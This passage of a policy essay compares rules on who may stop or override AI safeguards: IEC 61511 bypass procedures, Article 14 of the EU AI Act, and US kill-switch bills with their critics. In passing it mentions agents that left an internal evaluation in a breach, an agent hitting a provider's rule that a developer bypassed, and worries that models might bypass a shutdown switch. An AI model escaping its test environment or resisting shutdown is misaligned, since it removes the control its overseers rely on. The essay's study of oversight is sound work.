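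By design, it is easier to stop a plant than to keep it running without protection. IEC 61511 normally requires a way to trigger the shutdown manually, without relying on the automatic logic. The plant then stays shut down until someone resets it.

These rules address what went wrong at Wootton Bassett, where the train crew disabled the brake protection without anyone else's approval and had no substitute for it. They would not help much in a firm that expects its workers to disable guards, as some of the German metalworking firms did. They also depend on staff knowing what the bypassed function protects against. A developer whose agent has hit a provider's secret rule may not know which danger the substitute has to cover, and a colleague asked to approve the bypass may not know either.

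### Whether the EU AI Act gives people a right to override a safeguard

The process industries restrict who may remove an automatic stop, while the European Union's AI Act focuses on what the people overseeing a system must be able to do. Article 14 covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run electricity supplies. Once the Act's high-risk rules take effect, providers will have to design these systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure.

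Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. It does not mention the opposite error of overriding a machine that is right. For systems that identify people from biometric data, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The article leaves unclear whether the right to override an AI system's output covers a safeguard that stops the system. The argument that it does relies on the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes decisions among the outputs. On this reading, a classifier built into a high-risk system makes a decision when it blocks an action, so the overseer should be able to reverse that decision.

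The argument against letting people override a protective block is that Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On this reading, people get the power to override so that they can keep the system from doing harm, and a provider that lets them switch off a protective block could defeat that purpose. The article also requires these powers only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so it could allow a stop that people cannot override.

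Under the Act, a separate safeguard could also count as a high-risk system itself if it is AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity. Article 14 would then apply to the safeguard directly. But the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so many of the classifiers in this debate would probably not be high-risk. An ordinary coding agent like the one in the Cursor thread would usually not be high-risk either.

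The argument against a right to override is stronger when the stop leaves everything safe. When stopping is dangerous, as it was for the patients whose treatment was delayed in the Philadelphia prescribing trial, the purpose of Article 14 supports an override. Even then, not everyone who meets a block would have the right to lift it, because the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could probably comply by letting an on-call pharmacist release a blocked prescription, under conditions like those for a bypass in a chemical plant.

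### Incidents without a usable stop

Rules on overriding a stop matter only if there is a stop to override. In *The Law of Stop* (September 2026), Perez found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed. If all of the roughly 190 incidents he left out had involved a stop, the share without one would still be about 69 per cent.

The figure does not show that 80 per cent of AI systems lack a stop. A working stop can prevent an incident that might otherwise have been reported, so a collection of incidents will contain too many systems without one. Reporters may also leave out a stop that nobody used. Perez's two language models classified the incidents from the same accounts, so agreement between them would not rule out such omissions. Someone could test the method by asking the companies in a random sample of incidents what controls they had.

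### Shutdown proposals and guidance at the end of 2026

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

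The posted text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut the system down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, and the government would have no shutdown control of its own.

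The bill has no clause on when an order ends. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The company's customers would have no such route. The company would have to tell them, as far as practicable, about the order and how it might affect them, but would not have to disclose the evidence behind it. They would therefore face a stop they could not verify. Interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction would count as a covered incident, and the wording does not limit this to interference by the AI system. But the fines, up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, fall on the covered company. The bill has no penalty for a smaller customer who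 moves the work to another model.

Under the bill, Homeland Security would have to use audits, operating data or inspections to verify that the company had carried out an order. This would show whether the stop halted the system, but the check would happen only after an emergency, and the department that gave the order would carry it out. The bill does not require anyone to measure how often a company's automatic safeguards raise false alarms or miss real problems.

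Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to stop with the developer. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance it by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Shutting down such software could remove alerts that protect patients.

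A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with the people who run agents. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the act would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to develop standards for identifying agents and their operators, monitoring agents in real time, and granting and revoking their access.

The table sets the two shutdown bills beside the older rules.

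| Rule | Who may stop the system | Who may lift or bypass the stop | Operators who work around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 and regulators' guidance | The automatic function, or a person by hand | Authorised staff, under recorded conditions | They breach the site's bypass procedure |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Unclear for automatic safeguards | No rule in the article itself |
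| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security, acting through the company | Homeland Security or a court, with no set end date | Interference is a covered incident, but fines fall on the company |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | The developer | Not stated in news reports | Not stated in news reports |

In September, senators from both parties expected none of the AI bills then before Congress to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues suggested that states may act faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*,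 2026).

A California executive order of 18 September calls for independent verification, which concerns who checks a safeguard, not who may order or lift a stop. A governor's executive order mainly directs state agencies, so a general duty on private developers would normally need a statute or an agency rule.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, an advisory body, published guidance in August that does not give it the power to order a stop. An organisation that follows the guidance still has to decide who may stop a system, who may restart it, and what happens to staff who work around a stop.

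### Could a shutdown power do harm?

Critics of the Kill Switch Act worry that a government could misuse it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the measure is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The June order against Claude Fable 5 showed that a government can already take a model offline without disclosing its specific grounds. The bill would at least require the government to act proportionately and report its reasons to Congress, and it would provide a way to challenge orders in court. But it would add a new power without removing the old one, and an order could do lasting damage before a court ruled. Having orders expire unless the Secretary renewed them with fresh evidence would limit this risk, much as a time limit does for a bypass in a chemical plant.

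An attacker might also forge an order. The bill does not specify how a company should verify that an order is real, though the few large companies it covers could contact the department before acting. They must also confirm to the Secretary that they have carried out any order, which would quickly expose a forgery, but only after the false stop had begun. The risk is greater for agents that accept shutdown messages automatically, and a signature check like the one in *ShutdownMod* would help protect them.

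One of the bill's triggers could come too late, because it requires unintended conduct to have already caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Another could be too broad. It covers any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum harm. Read literally, this could include a coding agent that drifts from its user's request. The sponsors' answer is a graduated response, in which an order could slow a system or disable one capability instead of shutting everything down. The Secretary must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup or an earlier version, which would reduce the harm from a needless stop.

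The power might also not cover the incident that prompted it, because the bill excludes conduct during structured testing and the Hugging Face breach began in an internal evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the text is unclear on this point. The German broadcaster DW says a shutdown would still depend on the companies' cooperation, and reports concerns that future models might bypass the switch. According to Giella, Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He would prefer mandatory monitoring, but someone who detects a dangerous agent still needs a way to halt it.

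Thierer also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, creating what he calls a "false baseline of safety". The bill is open to this criticism because a company could comply by maintaining a shutdown mechanism even if its everyday safeguards were inaccurate. If independent testers published each safeguard's false alarms, misses and halting times, customers could compare how well companies' safeguards work, not only whether they have a shutdown mechanism.
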